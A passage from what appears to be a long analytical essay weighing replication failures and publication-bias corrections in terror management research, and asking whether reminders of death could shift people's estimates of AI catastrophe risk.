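Weighting the four results by their precision gives an average of about 0.06, with an interval from roughly zero to 0.12. This figure is rough because the experiments used different essays and scored them differently. Still, the results are consistent with one another and far below the 0.82 of the 2010 review. An experiment would need about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06, while the typical experiment in that review had about 25.

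An effect this small would hardly matter for judgements about AI catastrophe. Suppose people's estimates of its probability have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the effect on how much people like an author carries over in full to those estimates. A reminder of death would then shift the average estimate by about one point. If people with opposing worldviews moved in opposite directions, each group would still move by only about one point.

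Researchers who wanted the effect to appear have also failed to find it. In *Not so terrifying after all?*, Stanislav Treger, Erik Benau and Alix Timko report five studies, all of Americans, that they designed to extend the classic finding. They wanted to test, for example, whether a sense of belonging explains worldview defence, which required the defence to appear first. It did not appear, and the combined effect across the five studies did not differ significantly from zero.

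Two of the five studies repeated the bond-setting task from the 1989 experiments. Among 203 people, those who had written about death set an average bond of $383, against $328 for the rest. Among 103 people in the next study, those who had written about death set a lower average bond than those who had written about dental pain, $244 against $321. Neither difference was statistically significant. In 1989, only students who disapproved of prostitution had reacted to the reminder of death, but in these two studies people's attitudes to prostitution made no detectable difference to how they responded.

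In the study of 203 people, 47 participants wrote about all human life suddenly coming to an end, the condition closest to a warning about AI. The bonds they set and their ratings of an anti-American author were similar to those of participants who wrote about dental pain or about losing all their friends and family. With groups this small, only a large effect would have shown up.

These five studies deserve less weight than the preregistered ones. Treger, Benau and Timko did not preregister them, and combined them because all of them had failed, so the average probably understates the true effect. They also looked for the effect in many subgroups and found a few significant results that did not hold up. In the first study, for instance, more religious participants judged the anti-American author more harshly after a reminder of death, but the same test in the second study was not significant.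 Many published reports of mortality salience effects among people with a particular trait may have come from similar searches.

### Does the writing task bring death to mind at the right time?

One possible reason for all these null results is that a few minutes of writing about death doesn't make people think about death very much. Rife and colleagues tested this by repeating a 2012 experiment by Trafimow and Hughes in 22 laboratories. The 3,447 participants, students in 11 countries, took part online and wrote about either death or dental pain. Half then went straight to a word task, while the other half first read an article about a renovated hotel and answered four questions on it. The word task was either the usual one with word fragments or making five words from a set of letters.

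Writing about death did bring it to mind slightly. On the fragment task, students who had written about death completed an average of 0.17 more death-related words than those who had written about dental pain (interval 0.06 to 0.29), or about one extra word for every six students. On the other task, the difference was only 0.06 words.

The timing was the opposite of what the theory's two-stage account predicts. Among students who had written about death, those who read the hotel article first completed, on average, 0.20 fewer fragments with death-related words than those who went straight to the task. The other word task showed the same pattern. Students who spent longer on the article also did not consistently produce more death-related words.

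This contradicts a 2015 meta-analysis by Steinman and Updegraff, who found more death-related thoughts in studies with longer delays. They compared published studies that differed in many ways besides the delay. Rife and colleagues assigned the delay at random and registered their analysis in advance, so their result deserves more weight. A defender of the theory could say that reading one short article takes too little time for the thoughts to return. That might explain the low scores after the delay, but not why scores were highest with no delay, when people should have been suppressing the thoughts.

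The pandemic makes the result harder to interpret. Rife and colleagues collected data for about a year, starting in the spring of 2020. They think the constant news of illness should have made thoughts of death more common and, if anything, inflated the effects they measured. But students already thinking about death all day might also have been harder to remind of it.

The journal published two commentaries. One of them, *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption*, argues that the theory's supporters invented suppression and rebound after the fact to explain why they often found worldview defence only after a delay. Two experiments have now contradicted the assumption, and the commentary warns that ignoring them "trends toward degenerative science", meaning research that keeps protecting a theory without learning anything new from it.

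An assumption added late can still be right. Scientists often revise a theory to fit an odd result, and the revision is justified if it then correctly predicts something new. This one predicted that death-related words would be scarce at first and more common later, but the largest test found the reverse. The theory's defenders now need another explanation of why the delay should matter.

*Multilab Replications Provide Theoretical and Methodological Insight* is more favourable to the theory. It accepts that death-related thoughts are strongest immediately after people write about death, but points out that they were rare even then. Only 23% of students who did the loose-letters task straight after writing about death produced any death-related word. Perhaps worldview defence starts only when thoughts of death become fairly strong. The commentary compares this to asking people to touch a hotplate.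 A warm plate feels warmer than a cool one, but neither hurts, and it would be a mistake to conclude that heat has nothing to do with pain.

This is a fair point about the replications, few of which measured how much the writing made people think about death. Sætrevik and Sjåstad did check at the end of their Norwegian experiment, and found no sign that death was more on the minds of students who had written about it. But the hotplate argument also counts against the older studies, which mostly used the same writing task and often reported large effects. If the task is too weak to trigger worldview defence now, proponents need to explain why it was strong enough then. The floor effect was also less of a problem on the word-fragment task, where 81% of the students who began it straight after writing about death completed at least one death-related word.

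Rife and colleagues suggest that future experiments should drop the delay. If death-related thoughts drive worldview defence, the effect should be easier to detect while those thoughts are strongest. Finding it without a delay would still mean rewriting the two-stage account. The writing task may also make people think of death just as writing about dentists makes them think of teeth, with no special defence involved. Rife and colleagues propose comparing death with other topics to find out.

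The dispute affects what the theory predicts about someone reading a warning about AI. In the original account, thoughts of death influence the reader's judgement later, without the reader noticing. In the pattern Rife and colleagues found, thoughts of death peak during or just after reading and then fade, so any influence on judgement would more likely be brief, and the reader would have a better chance of noticing it.

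### Do large replications blunt a delicate effect?

The social psychologist Roy Baumeister has argued against terror management theory for decades, yet he reports that his own laboratory has found worldview defence more than a dozen times. This makes the effect harder to dismiss as a statistical illusion. In *Multi-Site Replications in Social Psychology*, Baumeister, Bushman and Tice (2023) reviewed 36 large replication projects in the field and counted only four clear successes. They take the failure of Many Labs 4 as a sign that something may be wrong with such projects.

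Baumeister and colleagues think that researchers testing their own idea take great care to make participants pay attention. Pyszczynski told them that he was trained to start each session with some small talk, so that the participant would be alert and involved. A lab that contributes one small part of a huge project has less reason to bother, they think, since it will get its publication whatever the result. As evidence of low engagement, they note that these projects often discard 20% to 40% of their data and that many report that their manipulations did not work. They also suspect that journals find a failed replication more newsworthy than a successful one.

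The complaint about incentives does not fit Many Labs 4 well. Its organisers chose the study because they expected it to replicate, and the null result ruined the comparison they cared about. The complaint about discarded data does not fit well either. The published analysis dropped about a third of the participants, but mostly because of when they took part or how small their lab was. Only 56 of the 2,281 participants were missing answers to the main questions.

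The project directly tested whether care and expertise help produce the effect. The author-advised labs used a protocol that included many of the original authors' suggestions, and Hoogeveen and colleagues mention that participating labs had to film a practice session as a quality check. If careful handling brings out the effect, the author-advised labs should have found it, but they did no better than the in-house labs. In the seven larger author-advised labs, the estimate for all participants was 0.08, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.28.

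That interval is wide enough that the defenders could still be partly right. Expert advice might raise the effect from zero to 0.2, and a sample of 699 people would be too small to show it. Klein and colleagues also acknowledge that written advice may not convey whatever a good experimenter does in the room. They add that this would itself be a problem, because other researchers ought to be able to reproduce a finding from the published method. But the results from the author-advised labs do rule out an effect anywhere near 0.82, with or without rapport, under the protocol that the original authors helped to write.

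The results from Schindler and colleagues are another difficulty for the argument. They designed their own experiments, rather than contributing a small share of someone else's project, to fix what they saw as flaws in earlier replications. They tested their essays in advance and ran two of the experiments in a laboratory, and still found little or nothing. Large projects can also detect real but subtle effects. Rife and colleagues detected a difference of a fraction of a word, in unsupervised students working online, by pooling results from labs that would mostly have found nothing on their own.

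If the true effect were 0.06 and Baumeister had used groups of 25, only about one experiment in 25 would have reached significance in the right direction. His dozen successes would then have taken about 300 attempts, so luck alone is not a plausible explanation. Either the effect was larger in his laboratory, or he and his colleagues had enough freedom in choosing outcomes and subgroups to find it more often than chance would allow. The publications they cite date from 2006 to 2009, when psychologists rarely preregistered anything. Baumeister doubts the theory, so he had no wish for it to be true, but he needed significant results to publish as much as anyone did.

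A large preregistered experiment in Baumeister's or Pyszczynski's own laboratory would do much to settle the question if it included the small talk and measured how much participants were thinking about death. With about 480 people in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.18, the highest estimate that Hoogeveen and colleagues obtained from the critics' data sets.

Even if the defenders are right, their explanation would not help much in understanding how people judge AI risk. If the effect appears only when an experimenter has put the participant at ease, chosen an essay that matches their worldview and timed the questions correctly, it is unlikely to occur whenever someone skims an article about extinction. A bereavement or a frightening diagnosis might make people defend their worldview even if a short writing task does not, but the experiments described here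 did not test people in those situations.

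## What survives in the published studies after correcting for selective publication?

The large replications mostly tested worldview defence by having participants rate essay writers. Researchers have published hundreds of other experiments on reminders of death, with outcomes ranging from charitable giving to the appeal of a luxury car. Some of those effects could be real even if worldview defence is not, and nobody is likely to repeat all the experiments with large samples. Researchers can instead estimate what the published record would show if journals had also printed the failures.

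Many failed studies must be missing from the published literature. *Is Terror Management Theory Immortal?* (2022), a Replicability-Index blog post by the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, reports that 95% of the main hypothesis tests in a hand-coded set of studies were significant. From the strength of those results, Schimmack estimated that only about 9% of the studies should have produced significant results.

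### How the corrections work

Selective publication inflates effects most in small studies. The table shows what the average published effect would be if editors accepted only significant results in the predicted direction.

| People in each group | Published average if the true effect is 0.2 | Published average if there is no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| 400 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

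Published studies with 25 people per group look almost the same whether or not the effect exists. But the published effects shrink as the studies get bigger, and two methods, PET and PEESE, use this pattern. They plot each study's effect against its standard error, the typical size of its chance error, and extend the trend to an imaginary study with no error.

PET extends a straight line and PEESE a curve. With equal numbers of published studies in each row of the table, PET correctly gives 0.00 when there is no effect, but only 0.07 when the true effect is 0.2. PEESE correctly gives 0.20 in the second case, but 0.14 when there is no effect. Researchers therefore usually report PET, and switch to PEESE only if PET finds a significant positive effect. Both methods can mislead if true effects vary widely. They can also mislead if researchers recruit more people when they expect a weaker effect,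 because small studies would then show larger effects even if journals published everything.

Selection models estimate how much less likely journals are to publish a non-significant result than a significant one. If journals publish only one in four non-significant results, each published one has to count as four. These models usually also assume that the true effects of different studies follow a bell curve.

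The other two methods use only significant results. P-curve examines how far the p-values fall below the conventional threshold of 0.05. If there is no effect, a fifth of these p-values should be below 0.01, compared with about three-quarters if studies have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

A study's power is its chance of getting a significant result. The z-curve method estimates power while allowing it to differ between studies. Its *expected replication rate* is the share of significant studies that would be significant again if repeated exactly with new participants. Its *expected discovery rate* is the share of all studies, including unpublished ones, that would be significant. The discovery rate is harder to estimate because it depends on the unpublished studies.

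### Six answers from one literature

*Managing the terror of publication bias* (Chen, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) applied each of these methods to between 643 and 825 studies. The studies averaged about 28 people per condition. Positive effects in the table are in the direction the theory predicts.

| Method | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| PET | effect of −0.11 | −0.20 to −0.02 |
| PEESE | effect of 0.25 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
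| Selection model | effect of 0.36 | not given here |
| P-curve | 25% power | 21% to 29% |
| Z-curve, expected replication rate | 19% | 12% to 26% |
| Z-curve, expected discovery rate | 8% | 5% to 17% |

Taken literally, the PET result means that reminders of death have a slight effect in the opposite direction from the one predicted. But the estimate is unstable. It rose to 0.29 when the researchers dropped the largest tenth of the effects, although removing large effects would normally lower an average.

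Chen and colleagues concluded that some of the studies reflect real effects, that most had too few participants, and that many individual findings may be spurious. They advised researchers planning replications to follow expert guidance strictly and to assume an *r* of 0.18, which corresponds to the selection model's estimate. Converted to *d*, that is

$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}} = \frac{0.36}{0.984} \approx 0.37$$

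A study with 28 people per condition has only about a 27% chance of detecting an effect of this size. For an 80% chance, the number needed in each condition is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} = \frac{15.7}{0.366^2} \approx 117$$

where 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and 0.84 from the desired 80%. Even on this fairly generous estimate, nearly three-quarters of typical experiments should have failed. Chen and colleagues suggested 200 people per condition, which would raise the chance of success to about 95% if the effect really is 0.37.

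That estimate depends heavily on the selection model's assumption that journals are equally willing to publish non-significant results in the predicted direction and in the opposite direction. Only about 2% of the effects in the data are negative, so this assumption is hard to believe. When Schimmack allowed the two publication rates to differ in Replicability-Index's *Why Most Meta-Analyses (in Psychology) Could Be False* (2026), the estimated average was −0.34.

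The negative figure isn't credible either. The published effects look like the upper part of a very wide bell curve, so the model implies that the lower part also exists and that journals suppressed a huge number of experiments with results opposite to the theory's predictions. It is more likely that the true effects don't follow a bell curve. But if one reasonable change can move the estimate from 0.36 to −0.34, the model gives little support for planning a study around 0.37.

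### Could every significant result be a false positive?

Chen and colleagues had not planned to use z-curve but added it after Schimmack, who helped develop the method, posted a z-curve analysis of their data on Twitter. In *An Average Power Primer*, Soto and Schimmack (2026) draw a much bleaker conclusion from the published result. The interval for the expected discovery rate reaches down to 5%, the rate of significant results that chance alone would produce if reminders of death had no effect.

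A formula published by Sorić in 1989 converts the discovery rate into the largest share of significant results that could be false:

$$\text{maximum false share} = \left(\frac{1}{\text{discovery rate}} - 1\right) \times \frac{0.05}{0.95}$$

Suppose researchers ran 1,000 studies and 170 of them (17%) had significant results. The share of false positives would be highest if every study of a real effect had a significant result. In that case, about 874 studies tested effects that don't exist, and 5% of those, or 44, were significant by chance. That is 26% of the 170 significant results. At a discovery rate of 5%, all the significant results could be false positives. For terror management research, the maximum share of false positives among significant results is therefore between 26% and 100%, with a central estimate of 58%. The corresponding upper limits were 21% in a study of medical research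 and 30% in one of emotion research.

The z-curve analysis also estimates how often exact repeats of the significant studies would succeed. If every significant result were a false positive, about 5% of repeats would succeed, but the interval for this expected replication rate is 12% to 26%. Soto and Schimmack accept that this rules out a literature made up entirely of false positives, although their abstract still presents that as possible. The expected replication rate is the better guide here because estimating it requires less guesswork about unpublished studies.

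Fifteen of the results are too strong to have come from chance or flexible analysis, but Replicability-Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* points out that calculation errors or fraud could have produced them. Without those 15, the expected replication rate would still be about 17%, so they cannot fully explain why the rate is above 5%.

Other statisticians question the methods themselves. Pek, Hoisington-Shaw and Wegener (2024) argue that power describes what a study might find before anyone runs it, so estimating it afterwards is a basic mistake. Soto and Schimmack reply that a coin's outcome is fixed once it has landed, but a long series of tosses is still evidence about whether the coin is fair. This is a good reply for a set of 800 studies, though not for a single study.

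Chen and colleagues counted the p-curve result as evidence that some effects are real, but *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure* (Morey and Davis-Stober, 2025) shows that p-curve's tests lack the properties its developers claimed for them. The case for some real effects therefore depends more on z-curve's estimate of the replication rate.

### What "some nonzero effects" would mean

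Chen and colleagues wrote that "there must be some nonzero underlying effects" in the studies. Schimmack's main objection is that this is nearly useless if nobody can tell which effects they are. At least two very different literatures would have a replication rate of 19%:

- Every study tests a real but small effect of about 0.29, which an experiment with 28 people per condition detects 19% of the time.
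- About one significant result in five comes from a study that had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and the rest are flukes.

If the first description were right, a reminder of death would slightly influence almost everything psychologists have measured. Under the second, it would usually have no effect but matter a good deal in certain situations. Anyone applying the theory to AI would then need to know whether judging an extinction argument is one of those situations.

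Chen and colleagues lean towards the second kind of picture. Their selection model estimated that true effects had a standard deviation of 0.72 around the average of 0.36, so 95% of them would lie between −1.05 and 1.77. They attributed this wide range to differences in how researchers designed their studies. The range also fits the view of the theory's founders, who wrote in 2015 that "the effects of MS [mortality salience] are never really main effects". They meant that a reminder of death affects people differently depending on their worldview and self-esteem, so a small average could hide strong reactions.

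An earlier version of *Managing the terror of publication bias*, a preregistered p-curve analysis of 860 studies, gives this argument mixed support. Power was higher in studies with several delay tasks, as expected under the two-stage account. But it was also higher in studies that tested for an effect on everyone than in those that tested for one only in particular people or conditions. That need not mean the more specific effects are smaller, since detecting a difference between two effects usually takes a much larger sample.

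Schimmack found no good evidence that power varied between the studies. With the 15 extreme results excluded, a model in which every study had 12% power fitted the significant results about as well as one in which power varied. This removes the main statistical reason for thinking that a group of strong effects remains to be found, although the effects may still differ, because weak data can hide real differences.

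Better research practices have not settled the matter either. Chen and colleagues reported stronger evidence in studies published after 2011, when psychologists began to reform their methods. Schimmack found that anywhere from 12% to 100% of the significant results in studies published after 2015 could be false.

### Two sets of numbers for the same studies

Much of the disagreement about variation comes from using different data. Chen and colleagues applied PET-PEESE and the selection models to a dataset of effect sizes, but applied p-curve and z-curve to a dataset of test statistics for each study's main hypothesis. In Replicability-Index's *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses* (2025), Schimmack ran the different methods on both datasets. Within each dataset, the methods mostly agreed after accounting for whether they averaged all studies or only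 the significant ones. The effect-size data produced much larger and more varied effects than the test statistics did.

A later post, Replicability-Index's *Managing the Terror of Meta-Analyses*, identifies a mistake that would explain this. Researchers comparing two groups may report either a *t* or an *F* statistic, and *F* is *t* squared. Schimmack says that whoever compiled the effect sizes entered *F* values as though they were *t* values. With 28 people per group, a *t* of 2 corresponds to an effect of 0.53. If it was reported as an *F* of 4 and entered as a *t* of 4, the effect would become 1.07. A *t* of 3 would become 9, raising the effect from 0.80 to 2.41. The error exaggerates strong results the most, so it inflates both the average and the apparent variation.

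The table compares the original effect sizes with effect sizes that Schimmack calculated from the test statistics.

| Estimate | Original effect sizes | Effects from test statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Selection model, average | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Selection model, standard deviation of true effects | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Range containing 95% of true effects | −1.05 to 1.77 | −0.16 to 0.50 |
| PET | −0.11 | 0.05 |
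| Z-curve, average of positive effects | 0.63 | 0.12 |

With the second set of numbers, the methods no longer conflict much. They point to a small average effect, perhaps between 0.05 and 0.17, with little variation. The recommended *r* of 0.18 would be about twice as large as it should be. Detecting an effect of 0.17 with 80% power takes about 540 people per condition. The typical published study would have had about a 10% chance of detecting an effect that size. The 200 people per condition that Chen and colleagues suggest would raise the chance to only about 40%.

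Schimmack's account of the discrepancy has changed. In his 2025 post, he attributed it to the choice of which results to code, and in his July 2026 post he still treated the original effect sizes as sound, with a corrected average of 0.52. The mismatch between the datasets is therefore better established than its cause. Chen and colleagues shared their data, so anyone can check it against a sample of the original articles. Until someone does, 0.37 is best treated as an upper estimate for the average effect.

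### Reviews of narrower questions

A real effect might be easier to see in studies of similar questions. Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?*, combined experiments on whether reminders of death make people follow whichever social norm is on their mind. If they do, an extinction argument might make someone more worried when they read it on a forum where everyone is worried, but more dismissive when they read it among sceptics.

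The 64 effects averaged 0.34, with an interval from 0.26 to 0.41. Correcting for selective publication and flexible analysis gave estimates from −0.36 to 0.15, several of which were no longer significant. One of the researchers was Brian Burke, who led the 2010 review that found the large average effect, so the result is harder to dismiss as the work of hostile critics. The team called for large preregistered experiments that first check whether their materials bring the intended norm to mind.

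Consumer research gives a slightly more favourable result. Arendsen, Brugman and colleagues (2025), in *Terror Management Theory in the Consumer Domain*, found an average effect of 0.21 across 125 effects, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.28. The average was 0.29 for choices that protect a person's culture, such as preferring domestic products to foreign ones. This category is the closest to worldview defence. The researchers did not correct these averages for selective publication, although they did look for dissertations and ask authors for other relevant work. They calculated that detecting an effect of 0.21 takes 357 people per condition, and only two of the studies were that large.

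Their review also shows how easily the theory can fit opposite findings. One team predicted that a reminder of death would make people like a Mercedes more because it is a luxury, and found this when participants knew that others could see their response. Another predicted that a reminder would make people like a new Mercedes less because it is new, and also found this. Across 112 experiments, 66% of those that predicted an overall effect of the reminder reported one, compared with 27% of those that did not. Good theorists could produce this gap by predicting where effects occur, but so could researchers who wrote their predictions after seeing the results. Preregistration helps rule out the second explanation, but only one of the papers included preregistered studies.

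### What these effects would do to an estimate of AI risk

Suppose again that people's estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Multiplying an effect size by 20 then gives the shift in the average estimate, in percentage points. This is only an illustration, since none of these reviews measured beliefs about AI.

| Source of the effect size | Effect size | Shift in the average estimate |
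|---|---|---|
| Klein and colleagues | 0.07 | 1.4 points |
| Replicability-Index, effects from test statistics | 0.17 | 3.4 points |
| Chen and colleagues, recommended assumption | 0.37 | about 7 points |

A shift of 7 points would be worth worrying about because it could move a group's average estimate from 10% to 17%, which might change how much its members would pay to reduce the risk. But if half the people in a group had just thought about death, that would account for only about 3% of the variation in the group's estimates. If the shift were 1.4 points, it would account for about 0.1%.

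The calculation assumes that a reminder of death affects probability estimates as much as it affects ratings of an essay's author or the appeal of a product. It also assumes that reading about AI has the same effect as the writing task, and that everyone's estimate shifts in the same direction and by the same amount. Someone who puts the risk at 2% cannot lower it by 7 points, so a downward shift in the average would have to come mostly from people with higher estimates.

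The least certain assumption is that the effect lasts. In the usual experiment, participants answer within minutes of thinking about death. A researcher who reads a frightening article on Monday and answers a survey on Friday would show the full 7-point shift only if the effect had not faded at all.

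## Do beliefs about death change how people judge a claim that humanity will end?

In most of the experiments described so far, people thought about their own death and then rated the author of an essay. Someone judging an argument about AI catastrophe is considering a threat to everyone and deciding whether to accept a factual claim. Studies of pandemics, end-of-the-world predictions and the theory of evolution come closer to that situation.

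### Does a threat to everyone bring one's own death to mind?

AI warnings can work like the writing task only if they make people think about dying. Pandemics are a rough comparison because they also endanger whole populations. Earlier experiments found that after writing about catching Ebola or swine flu, people completed more word fragments to form death-related words.

*Do Pandemics Trigger Death Thoughts?* (Leung, Chew and Caltabiano, 2024) reports two online experiments of this kind. In the first, 203 people wrote about their own death, dental pain or catching a new flu virus. Some of the flu group read that the virus killed 1% of those infected, and the rest read that it killed 0.02%. Participants then completed the usual 25 word fragments, either straight away or after a delay.

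Every group completed about two death-related words on average. Neither the flu viruses nor writing about one's own death made a significant difference, but the experiment was too small to find a subtle effect. When Rife and colleagues had students write about their own death, the students completed only 0.17 more death-related words on this task. Detecting a difference that small would take about 540 people per condition, and Leung and colleagues had about 50.

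They preregistered their second experiment, which had 163 participants and used what they hoped were more sensitive measures. In one task, people pressed the space bar whenever a string of letters formed a real word. If death is on someone's mind, they should recognise words like "grave" more quickly. The table gives average response times in milliseconds.

| Type of word | After writing about severe flu | After writing about own death | After writing about dental pain |
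|---|---|---|---|
| Death-related | 496.0 | 522.2 | 545.5 |
| Positive | 493.4 | 515.4 | 541.7 |
| Threatening, but not about death | 523.5 | 546.2 | 569.7 |

People who had written about severe flu recognised death-related words significantly faster than those who had written about dental pain. Leung and colleagues concluded that the pandemic had brought death to mind. The flu group also responded significantly faster to positive words, and the researchers suggested that people were looking for something cheerful to help them cope.

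A simpler explanation is that the flu group seems to have been quicker at the task in general. In the table, it was faster by 50 milliseconds on death-related words, 48 on positive words and 46 on threatening words. These differences are almost the same size, although the last was not statistically significant. The group's overall speed could be due to chance or to how the researchers cleaned the data. They dropped 372 of the 535 complete responses, for reasons such as copied essays and too many errors, so the people who remained in each group may not have been comparable.

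Two other measures, a test of attention and a death anxiety questionnaire, showed no differences between the groups. The experiments therefore provide little evidence that reading about a collective threat brings one's own death to mind. However, a flu that kills one patient in a hundred is much less deadly than human extinction. Some participants also wrote that they weren't worried because precautions would protect them, and readers of an AI warning have no obvious similar precautions to take.

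### An article predicting the end of humanity

An argument that humanity will end might threaten people even if it doesn't make them picture their own death. Terror management theory predicts that it will threaten them less if they believe in an immortal soul.

*It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine* (Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016) tested this prediction in five studies, the most direct test so far of how beliefs about death affect reactions to an extinction claim. As Levesque (2016) explains in *Belief in the immortal soul makes believers more accepting...*, participants thought the research was about personality and the evaluation of scientific articles. The researchers had asked about their religion weeks earlier so that they would not guess the connection. Participants then read an article predicting the end of the world, and the researchers counted disagreement with it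 as resistance.

The first study found that people who firmly believed in an immortal soul resisted the article less than people who did not. The second study, with 81 people, added an unrelated scientific article to test whether believers were more willing to agree with anything that sounded scientific. Both groups accepted that article about equally, but believers were again more accepting of the one about the end of the world.

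That rules out general agreeableness. But many religions teach that the world will end, so believers may have accepted the prediction because it fitted what they already expected, rather than because they felt protected from death.

The remaining studies are more informative because the researchers changed what people were thinking about. In the third study, some of the 80 participants first filled in a questionnaire that brought symbolic immortality to mind. Among participants who believed in a soul, those who completed the questionnaire agreed with the article less than those who did not. A religious expectation that the world will end can't explain this difference, since both groups were believers.

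The fourth study, with 144 people, compared the symbolic immortality questionnaire with reminders of death and of dental pain. People who believed in a soul agreed with the article less after the questionnaire than after either reminder. Thinking about a legacy therefore increased their resistance, but the result gives no reason to think that a reminder of death would do the same.

Believers may have resisted the article because thinking about their influence on the world reminded them of people they loved and did not want to die. To test this, the fifth study moved the end of the world to between 50 and 200 years in the future. Lifshin said this would spare participants' friends and relatives, and even their future children and grandchildren. The pattern persisted among 74 people. But the longer timescale only partly addresses the objection, because a child born five years after the study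 would be 45 if the end came after 50 years.

The samples are a bigger problem. Lifshin and colleagues argue that symbolic immortality matters differently to people who believe in a soul and people who don't. Testing that means estimating the questionnaire's effect in each group and then comparing the two effects, which is called testing an interaction. If the 80 people in the third study divided evenly, there were 20 in each of the four combinations of belief and questionnaire. With *n* people in each combination, the typical chance error in the comparison, measured in standard deviations, is

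$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{4}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{4}{20}} \approx 0.45$$

The difference between the two effects would have to be about 0.9 standard deviations to reach significance. If the questionnaire shifted believers by 0.37 standard deviations and had no effect on anyone else, researchers would need more than 900 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Chen and colleagues recommended the 0.37 figure, which is fairly generous, for planning mortality salience studies.

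It is also surprising that all five studies succeeded. If each had a 50% chance of success, which would be high for samples this small unless the effects were very large, the chance of all five succeeding would be about 3%. If each had an 80% chance, it would still be only 33%. Belief in a soul might have a very large effect on how people receive extinction claims, but unreported failures or flexible analysis could also explain the results. No other research team appears to have published a replication.

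Even if the findings are right, they don't show which group misjudged the article. People who don't believe in the soul may have rejected good evidence because it upset them, or they may have been right to doubt a sensational article that soul believers didn't question because it didn't bother them.

Kaslon, in *An existential function of doomsday*, used a similar article to test whether believing in doom can be comforting, as the projection claim requires. The study had 202 people read that either the end of the world or the end of bookstores was near. People who were cynical or felt that their lives lacked meaning were predicted to find more meaning in life after reading about the apocalypse, but they did not. Reading one article is a weak substitute for joining a community organised around preventing a catastrophe, so the projection claim could still be true.

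### Do death reminders change what people think of evolution?

Evolution is a useful comparison because it is a scientific claim that some people find bleak. In *Death and Science*, Tracy, Hart and Martens (2011) suspected that thinking about death makes people less willing to accept evolution and more drawn to intelligent design, the idea that a purposeful designer created life.

In five experiments, participants wrote about death or dental pain and then read short passages attributed to the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins, the intelligent design advocate Michael Behe, or both. They rated each author's intelligence and knowledge, and how far they agreed with him. Unlike participants in a typical worldview defence experiment, they also judged the theory itself, including whether "a great deal of evidence" supported it.

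The table shows how the death reminder changed the combined ratings, in standard deviations. A positive number means that people became more favourable.

| Participants | People | Intelligent design | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology students | 122 | +0.40 | no significant change |
| Students from 179 universities | 352 | no significant change | −0.24 |
| American adults | 832 | no significant change | −0.30 |
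| Psychology students who first read Carl Sagan | about 135 | −0.64 | no significant change |
| Natural science students | 99 | −0.35 | +0.33 |

The experiment with American adults is the most convincing. It had the largest sample, and the two passages were nearly identical apart from which theory they supported, so differences in writing style could not explain the result. The effect remained, at about 0.23 standard deviations, when Tracy and colleagues used only the two questions about the theory. This is some evidence that a reminder of death can change what people think is true as well as which author they like.

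In the passage, Sagan argued that people can find purpose in understanding nature even if they are only matter. Tracy and colleagues reasoned that students who had read it would no longer need intelligent design to make life seem meaningful. After a reminder of death, these students did become more hostile to intelligent design. Natural science students reacted similarly without reading Sagan, presumably because evolution already helped them make sense of the world.

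If the same process affected judgements about AI, a reminder of death would make most people less willing to accept an extinction argument, though perhaps not those who had built a meaningful life around the danger.

But the results were less consistent across the experiments than this account suggests. The reminder sometimes changed views of intelligent design and sometimes views of evolution. Tracy and colleagues attribute this to differences between the samples, such as psychology students' reluctance to reject evolution, but they developed much of that explanation after seeing the results. The about 130 psychology students in the Sagan experiment who did not read the passage should have responded like those in the first experiment. They moved slightly towards intelligent design, but the change was not significant.

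Religion also made little difference. Christians were more favourable to intelligent design overall, so they should have had more reason to defend it after thinking about death, but they reacted no more strongly than anyone else. Tracy and colleagues take this to mean that intelligent design appeals to almost everyone who needs reassurance. That may be right, but then the theory can explain the result whether or not people's existing beliefs matter.

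The statistical evidence is mixed too. The main results from the psychology students, the students across North America and the natural science students all had *p*-values between 0.03 and 0.05. Studies with a good chance of detecting a real effect would usually produce lower values. The separate changes among natural science students were significant only on a one-tailed test, which makes significance easier to reach by counting only evidence in the predicted direction.

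Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of these experiments. The nearest later test is a registered report by Zarzeczna and Preston (2025), *Meaning in Science as a Response to Existential Threat*. They set out to extend *Scientific faith* (Farias, Newheiser and colleagues, 2013), in which 60 secular people showed a stronger belief in science after writing about death. Zarzeczna and Preston analysed data from 697 nonreligious people in Britain and the United States. They measured how much spiritual meaning people found in science, for example whether it made them feel "deeply connected to everything".

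People who had written about death scored 4.61 on a seven-point scale, and those who had written about dental pain scored 4.52, a difference of 0.07 standard deviations (interval −0.07 to 0.22). The data were about seven times as probable if there was no effect as if there was one. This counts against Tracy and colleagues' explanation of why natural science students reacted differently. If people who find meaning in science turn to it when they think about death, some sign of that should have appeared here. But the result doesn't refute Tracy and colleagues, because finding meaning in science is different from accepting a scientific theory.

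Zarzeczna and Preston also found that only 35% of the people who wrote about death expressed anxiety about it, compared with 56% of those who wrote about dental pain. Of those who wrote about death, 29% said they were not afraid of it. Excluding people who were not afraid barely changed the study's result. Defenders of terror management theory can reply that the fear does not have to be conscious. Even so, the number of secular people who say they don't fear death is a reason for caution about attributing a stranger's views on AI to that fear.

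### What people who expect the end of the world think about global risks

Many people already believe that the world will end. Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common*, studied how these beliefs relate to judgements about present dangers. They surveyed 2,079 people in six pilot studies in Canada and the United States, and 1,409 Americans in a preregistered main study.

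StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) describes a questionnaire that measures five dimensions of belief about the end of the world: how soon it will come, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will cause it, how much control people feel they personally have over it, and whether it will ultimately be good or bad. According to the article, the scale measures something distinct from anxiety about death.

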